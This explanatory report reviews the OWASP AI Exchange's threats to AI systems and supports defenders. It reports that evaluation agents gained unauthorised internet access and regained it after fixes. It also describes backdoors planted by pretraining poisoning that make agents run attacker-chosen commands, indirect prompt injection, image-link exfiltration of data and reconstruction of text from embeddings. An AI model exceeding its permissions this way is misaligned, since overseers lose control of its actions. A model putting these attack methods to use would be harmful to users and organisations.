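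Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful behaviour and included the later training. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean data to turn models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters into agents that issue computer commands. The backdoor survived this training and made an agent issue a command chosen by the attacker. With 0.1% of the data poisoned and a rare string as the trigger, one 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 20% of test prompts. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that reliably produced gibberish, the same agent's rate for that trigger fell to 1.4%. Success rose with model size in every configuration, so larger models may be more vulnerable.

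Clean training sometimes deactivates a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%) made models comply with over 90% of harmful requests containing the trigger. Clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, then deactivated the backdoor. Hu and colleagues also used preference training, but it had almost no effect. A likely explanation is that safety preferences directly reward refusing harmful requests but have little to do with which commands an agent types.

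Sabotage follows a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse language models predicted clean text after training on partly corrupted data. If ε is the corrupted share and Δ the relative increase in perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), their results roughly fit

Δ ≈ C·ε^a

where C and a are positive numbers that vary with the model's size and the stage of training. Because the damage depends on the share, adding clean data reduces it.

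This matters for the first control in the table, more training data, which the Exchange recommends against data poisoning in general, provided the poisoned examples are few. The advice is sensible against sabotage but looks weak against a backdoor, since 250 documents are few by any standard and the extra clean text used to train the largest models gave no visible protection. An ensemble may do better, because splitting 250 documents at random among five models would leave each with about 50, fewer than the 100 that failed. However, each model would also learn from only a fifth of the data.

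### Data from the public web

Anyone can publish a web page, and language-model developers collect pages by the billion. If the number of documents needed to poison a model stays roughly constant, a larger collection gives an attacker more places to plant them without adding work. Filtering still makes the attack harder. If a filter removes 99% of the poisoned pages, an attacker who needs 250 in the final training set must get about 25,000 into the collection. But Hu and colleagues found that poison written as ordinary prose worked better than poison written as conspicuous sample conversations, and ordinary prose is harder for a filter to detect.

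Some datasets can also be poisoned after their makers have checked them. LAION-400M, a large image dataset, stores web addresses instead of the images, so whoever controls an address can later replace the picture. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of the dataset in this way, or roughly 40,000 images, at about $60. The Exchange recommends storing a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the content, for every entry so that later changes can be detected. Hashes do not help if the content was already malicious when the dataset's makers first collected it.

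### Triggers and the boundary with input threats

A backdoor attack has two steps, so the Exchange has two entries for it. Poisoning is covered under data poisoning in the development-time chapter, and triggering is covered under "evasion after data poisoning" among the input threats.

The controls fall into two fairly distinct groups. Those for data poisoning are meant to keep the backdoor out or remove it, and include protecting the training data, checking suppliers, examining samples, and pruning or retraining the model. For evasion after poisoning, OWASP starts from the controls for ordinary evasion, such as monitoring, restricted access and detection of unusual inputs. As with transfer attacks, it drops rate limits and other controls that slow the search for a working input, because an attacker who planted the trigger already has one. It also refers readers to the poisoning controls.

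Distorting inputs remains on the list, but how well it works depends on the trigger. Slight compression can destroy a fine noise pattern in an image, while a visible patch requires stronger and more varied changes. A related technique called STRIP alters an input repeatedly and checks how much the output changes. If it hardly changes, a trigger may be forcing it. The Exchange places STRIP under distortion of training data, although it tests inputs to a finished model.

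The double listing is useful because different people act at the two stages. A training team can inspect data, but the operator of a purchased model may be able to inspect only inputs and outputs. However, placing the second entry under evasion fits image classifiers better than language models, because a phrase that makes a chatbot comply with harmful requests has much the same effect as a jailbreak.

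Some triggers need no further action by the attacker after the data is poisoned. Hu and colleagues' most effective trigger was ordinary text likely to occur in a particular organisation's work. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on about 93% of prompts containing such text. The victim supplies the trigger unknowingly, so nobody has crafted an input and this step falls outside the Exchange's definition of an input threat. Filtering the trigger out would also disrupt normal work. Hu and colleagues recommend checking the agent's commands before they run, which works whatever the trigger is.

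### When a supplier trains the model

In its guide to choosing relevant threats, OWASP asks who trains or fine-tunes the model. An organisation that does this itself has to consider data poisoning and direct model poisoning. If a supplier does it, the customer treats both as a single threat, supply-chain model poisoning, and the supplier becomes responsible for most of the preventive controls. The customer's remaining options depend on how it obtains the model.

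| Arrangement | Who can keep poison out of training | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model hosted by a supplier | Supplier | Choose and question the supplier, test the model, limit its permissions |
| Supplier's model on the user's own machines | Supplier | All of the above, plus verify the file and prune or retrain the model |
| Supplier's model with the user's fine-tuning | Supplier for the original model, user for the added data | All of the above, plus protect and check the added data |
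| Model trained by the user | User, together with any data suppliers | All development-time controls |

Checking a supplier is hard. A digital signature can show that a model file is the one the supplier released, but not that the supplier's training data was clean. The Exchange also suggests scanning files for hidden code, looking for unexpected layers and running the model in isolation while watching its network activity. These checks are good at finding malicious software in a model file, but are unlikely to find a backdoor in the parameters, which behaves like any other learned association until the trigger appears. The supplier of a hosted model may also change it without notice, so even a careful test can soon be out of date.

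OWASP calls the supplier "responsible, but not accountable per se" for poisoned training data. The supplier is responsible for keeping the poison out, but the customer cannot assume that the supplier will answer for the consequences. OWASP advises customers to check contracts and warranties, and concedes that suppliers tend to disclose little about their defences. A customer who cannot find out what defences a supplier has must accept the risk, add protections or choose another supplier. If a bank buys a fraud detector that has been poisoned to approve any payment of one particular amount, the bank loses the money, and the contract determines whether it can recover any from the supplier.

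## Runtime conventional threats: breaking into the running system

Runtime conventional threats are attacks on a running AI system that use ordinary means, such as a stolen password or intercepted network traffic, but have consequences specific to AI. OWASP AI Exchange's *4. Runtime conventional security threats*, as it stood in late 2026, gives the example of an attacker who changes a model's behavior by hacking into a database that supplies text for the model's input.

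The Exchange gives little advice of its own on attacks that meet only the condition about means. In SQL injection, for example, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data, such as a search box, and the database executes them. The technique and the remedy are the same whether or not the application contains a model. The Exchange therefore refers readers to OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard and to OpenCRE, a catalogue that links requirements across security standards. Its one AI-specific tip is to check how a third party has configured a hosted model, including whether it monitors the inputs.

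The OWASP AI Exchange separates its chapters by attack surface, but it organises the entries in this one mostly by asset and impact, since other guides describe the attack methods. For example, an SQL injection that lets an intruder rewrite a chatbot's reference documents belongs under manipulated augmentation data. A 2025 copy of the Exchange had five entries in this chapter, and the editors have since added leaked augmentation data, manipulated augmentation data and agent escape.

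### The deployed model

An attacker who can write to a live server can change the model's parameters directly, without touching the training data, or alter the code that handles the model's inputs and outputs. Suppose a fraud detector gives each payment a score between 0 and 1, and the bank's software blocks anything above 0.8. An attacker who raises that threshold to 1 stops the software from blocking any payment, and checking the parameter file won't reveal the change. The Exchange therefore lists separate controls for the stored parameters and for the input and output code.

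The Exchange's entry on stealing a deployed model also covers side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers the model's structure, or even some parameter values, from its response times, power consumption or electromagnetic emissions. Random delays obscure the timing, and shielding blocks emissions. Timing attacks are hard to classify as break-ins, because an attacker may be able to time the responses to ordinary queries remotely. Rate limits would slow such an attack, but the Exchange lists them only for input threats.

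### Output that carries an attack

A language model can write text that other software executes. In cross-site scripting, a web page displays text that contains a script, and the reader's browser runs it. A chatbot's website is vulnerable if it inserts the model's replies into the page unchanged. The standard control is output encoding, which converts characters such as angle brackets so that the browser displays the script as text.

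The Exchange also includes a version of this attack that doesn't use a script. An attacker manipulates the model into adding an image to its reply, and the image's web address contains confidential text from the conversation. When the browser requests the image, the attacker's server receives the text. The Exchange acknowledges that this isn't injection by the classic definitions. Encoding may not stop it if the application normally displays images, so the application also has to restrict which addresses it loads images from.

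Output injection nearly reverses the group's definition, because the attacker typically gets the script into the reply by prompt injection, which is specific to AI, while the damage in the browser is conventional. It arguably belongs here because web developers prevent that damage the same way they would for a comment typed by a stranger.

### Leaked inputs

People put contracts, medical questions and source code into prompts, and an intruder can copy these from a log or intercept them in transit. The leak is worse if the log also identifies the user. Encryption protects prompts in transit and in storage, but a hosted model has to process them in clear text, so the supplier has a readable copy at least briefly. The supplier may have to keep a copy for longer, and OWASP notes that a US court made OpenAI retain its logs for a period. Sending less sensitive data to the supplier reduces the risk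 of both theft by an attacker and disclosure under a court order.

### Rebuilding documents from embeddings

Most chatbots that answer questions about a company's documents use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software splits the documents into chunks and represents each chunk's meaning as an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. It stores the embeddings in a vector database. When a user asks a question, the software computes an embedding for the question, finds the chunks with the most similar embeddings and adds their text to the prompt.

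The vector database adds another place from which the documents can leak. An intruder who steals only the embeddings may still be able to reconstruct the text, using a technique called embedding inversion. The Exchange reports that this technique has recovered about 50–70% of the words from sentence embeddings and exactly reconstructed up to 92% of short inputs.

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, obtained the 92% figure with a method called Vec2Text. The attacker has a stolen embedding e and can use the embedding model φ that produced it. The goal is to find the text

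x̂ = arg max cos(φ(x), e)

which is the text x whose own embedding points in the direction closest to e. The cosine is 1 if the directions are identical. Nobody can try every possible text, so a trained model makes a first guess from e. The attacker embeds the guess, and a correction model uses the difference between the two embeddings to improve it. This repeats up to 50 times. On Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens, the first guess was never exactly right. After 50 rounds, with several candidates kept at each step, 92% were. Simpler methods in the same test scored 47 to 67 out of 100 for overlap in words, roughly in line with the Exchange's lower figure.

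In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) applied Vec2Text to newer commercial embedding models, using texts of 60 to 80 characters and at most five rounds of correction.

| Test | Embedding model | Text | Exact recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | GTR-base | Wikipedia, 32 tokens | 92.0% |
| | GTR-base | Clinical notes, 32 tokens | 26.0% |
| | OpenAI ada-002 | Web passages, about 32 tokens | 60.9% |
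| | OpenAI ada-002 | Web passages, about 81 tokens | 8.0% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Health-related / general instructions | 47.4% / 24.5% |
| | Mistral mistral-embed | Health-related / general instructions | 31.6% / 18.5% |
| | GTR-base | Health-related / general instructions | 14.8% / 11.1% |

The 92% is a best case because the passages were short and the attack models had trained on similar ones. GTR-base gave only 11.1% on general instructions in the 2026 test, but the tests differed in data, training and rounds of correction, so the gap isn't evidence that one embedding model is safer than another. Health questions may have been easier because many start with the same phrases, such as "What are the symptoms of".

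The exact-recovery rate also understates the leak. At 81 tokens, the attack recovered only 8% of passages exactly, but the word-overlap score was still 84 out of 100. In the clinical notes, it recovered 89% of full names. Recovery worsened steadily with length, and companies often store chunks longer than the 128 tokens at which Morris and colleagues stopped, but a name and a diagnosis can be enough to do harm.

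Vec2Text needs separate training for each embedding model. Elaasar and Lopes took about 62 hours on five graphics processors to train it for text-embedding-3-small. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) describes a correction model that an attacker can train once on their own embedding model and reuse against others. Adding random noise to the stored embeddings is a partial defence. In one setting tested by Morris and colleagues, noise lowered retrieval quality by about 2% and cut the reconstruction score to 13% of its original value. They present noise as a defence against naive attacks, and an attacker who trains on noisy embeddings may do better.

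The evidence supports the Exchange's advice to treat a leaked vector database as a leak of the documents themselves. If the documents contain personal data, this can affect whether a company has to notify the regulator under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. The Exchange also advises protecting backups as strictly as the originals. When a company deletes a document, it also has to delete the document's chunks, embeddings and cached answers.

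### One false document, three labels

Suppose an attacker plants a page in the document store behind a company's chatbot. The page gives a false bank account number for a supplier, and the chatbot repeats the number to an accountant who is about to pay the supplier. The Exchange's text supports classifying this attack in three ways.

- **Data poisoning.** The development-time chapter of the OWASP AI Exchange extends this term to data for in-context learning, meaning information that a model takes from its prompt.
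- **Indirect prompt injection.** OWASP includes "stored injection", in which the harmful text waits in a retrieval index until a later session.
- **Augmentation data manipulation.** This covers false information inserted into a vector database, a system prompt or an agent's memory.

Which label fits depends mainly on what the page contains and how it got there. A page that only states a false number isn't prompt injection because it contains no instructions, but it becomes prompt injection if it also includes an instruction to disregard other pages about the supplier. If the attacker broke into the store, the attack is augmentation data manipulation in the strict sense, because the Exchange defines that as a conventional attack on the data. But the Exchange's own example involves no break-in. A customer sends a support request containing an invented return policy, an agent saves a summary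 in shared memory, and other agents repeat the policy to other customers. In practice, augmentation data manipulation seems to cover false content that arrives by any route.

Data poisoning is the least useful label because the model is already in operation and is not being trained on the page. Deleting the page and any copies in caches or agents' memories ends the attack, whereas deleting poisoned training data does not undo its effect on a model already trained on it.

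| Label | Controls it brings | Effect on a page that only states a false number |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Vetting of sources, checks for outliers and tampering, changes to training | May miss a single plausible page; changes to training do nothing |
| Indirect prompt injection | Marking retrieved text as untrusted, filtering out instructions, limiting the model's permissions | Little, since the model can treat the page purely as information and still repeat the false number |
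| Augmentation data manipulation | Limits on who can write, records of who wrote what, integrity checks before use | Keeps outsiders out and helps trace the page, but an authorised author can still add it |

The attack is best classified as augmentation data manipulation, and also as indirect prompt injection if the page contains instructions. Neither set of controls reliably catches a falsehood from someone with write access. Showing which document an answer came from at least lets the accountant check the answer and investigators find the page later.

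An attacker with access to the vector index can change which chunks the system retrieves without planting a document, and comparing the documents with their originals won't reveal the change. If the system still answers when retrieval or a permission check fails, the attacker may also be able to exploit this by causing the failure. OWASP therefore recommends that systems refuse to answer when such a step fails.

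### Agent escape

The Exchange defines agent escape as an autonomous agent operating outside its security boundary. The agent might use a tool without permission, enter a system outside its scope or go beyond its assigned task. A jailbroken model breaks its safety rules, for example by writing something it should have refused to write, but it may stay inside that boundary.

Jailbreaks and escapes need different defences. Model training and monitoring of whole conversations help against jailbreaks, while preventing escape requires permission checks in the surrounding software, where the model cannot override them. In the Exchange's example, a user pressures a coding agent over eight turns until it tries to list files it would not have tried to list at the start. The jailbreak works, but the agent's sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access, blocks the command. Using a permitted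 tool for an unassigned task also counts as an escape, and is harder to block because the software has to judge the purpose of an action as well as the permission for it. An agent with very broad permissions can also do serious harm without escaping.

The OWASP AI Exchange's definition of agent escape mentions no attacker, although the Exchange otherwise covers only attacks. To illustrate sandboxing, the Exchange uses an August 2026 postmortem in which OpenAI describes evaluation agents that gained unauthorised internet access, and regained it after OpenAI had tried to fix the problem. This looks like agent escape by the Exchange's definition, but no attacker was involved, so it falls outside the stated scope.

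Including the model's own mistakes makes sense for prevention, since OWASP AI Exchange's *1. General controls* recommends the same limits on a model's privileges against both mistakes and attacks. But after an attack, investigators can look for the injected text and block whoever wrote it, whereas if nobody attacked, they have to examine the task, the permissions and the model's training.

Treating escape as an outcome would be more consistent. The Exchange already treats goal hijacking, in which an agent pursues a changed objective, as an impact of prompt injection and related attacks, and doesn't give it a separate entry. Escape can likewise result from a jailbreak, an injected instruction or an error, none of which requires a conventional break-in.

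### A company chatbot, question by question

OWASP provides questions to help organisations narrow the full list of threats to those that apply to them. For example, an engineering firm might have a chatbot that answers employees' questions from internal reports, some of which only certain project teams may read. A supplier trains and hosts the language model, and the firm runs the website and the vector database. The chatbot can reply but cannot send email or change files.

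The supplier trains the model, so the firm has no training data or model of its own to lose. For the firm, poisoning before deployment is supply-chain model poisoning. Evasion also doesn't apply, because the chatbot doesn't classify anything.

The supplier also runs the model, so it has to protect the live parameters. The firm should still ask where the model runs, because a "private instance" may be a private connection to a shared model.

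The system adds a system prompt and passages from reports to the input. Both can leak, and attackers can manipulate both. Any report that quotes outsiders, for example from clients' emails, could also carry an indirect prompt injection. Vector databases rarely enforce the access rules of the original archive, so the firm has to restrict each search to documents the user may read. Telling the model to keep secrets isn't enough, since a prompt injection can override the instruction.

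**What is sensitive?** The employees' questions and the reports are, and the supplier receives both in readable form.

This chatbot apparently cannot take any actions, but it displays images and links, which can carry data out. It therefore has all three parts of what OWASP, citing Simon Willison, calls the "lethal trifecta": text that an attacker can influence, access to sensitive data and a way to send it out. Blocking images and links to outside addresses removes the third part. OWASP regards indirect prompt injection as only a theoretical threat if the sole concern is a data leak and the system has no way to send data to an attacker.

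| Group | Threats that remain | Who answers for them |
|---|---|---|
| Input threats | Direct and indirect prompt injection | Supplier for the model's resistance; firm for filtering, permissions and links |
| | Disclosure in output | Firm for its reports; supplier for its training data |
| | Resource exhaustion | Supplier for capacity; firm for usage limits and cost |
| Development-time threats | Supply-chain model poisoning | Supplier for prevention; firm for choosing and checking the supplier |
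| Runtime conventional threats | Runtime model poisoning | Supplier |
| | Input data leak | Both, each for its own systems; firm for what it sends |
| | Leak or manipulation of augmentation data | Firm for its database and system prompt; supplier for copies in prompts |
| | Output that carries an injection | Firm |
| | Generic attacks | Both, each for its own systems |

When the supplier is responsible for a protection, the firm still has to ask for evidence that it exists. If a customer cannot apply a control itself, OWASP recommends including that control in the requirements for the supplier.

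If the firm later lets the chatbot send email, an injected instruction could make it send a confidential report to an outsider. Agent escape also becomes possible, although OWASP's questions about actions don't lead the reader to that entry. One safeguard is to let the chatbot only write drafts, which an employee then sends from the mail program. As long as the chatbot can't change a draft after the employee has read it, the employee approves the message itself rather than the model's description of it.
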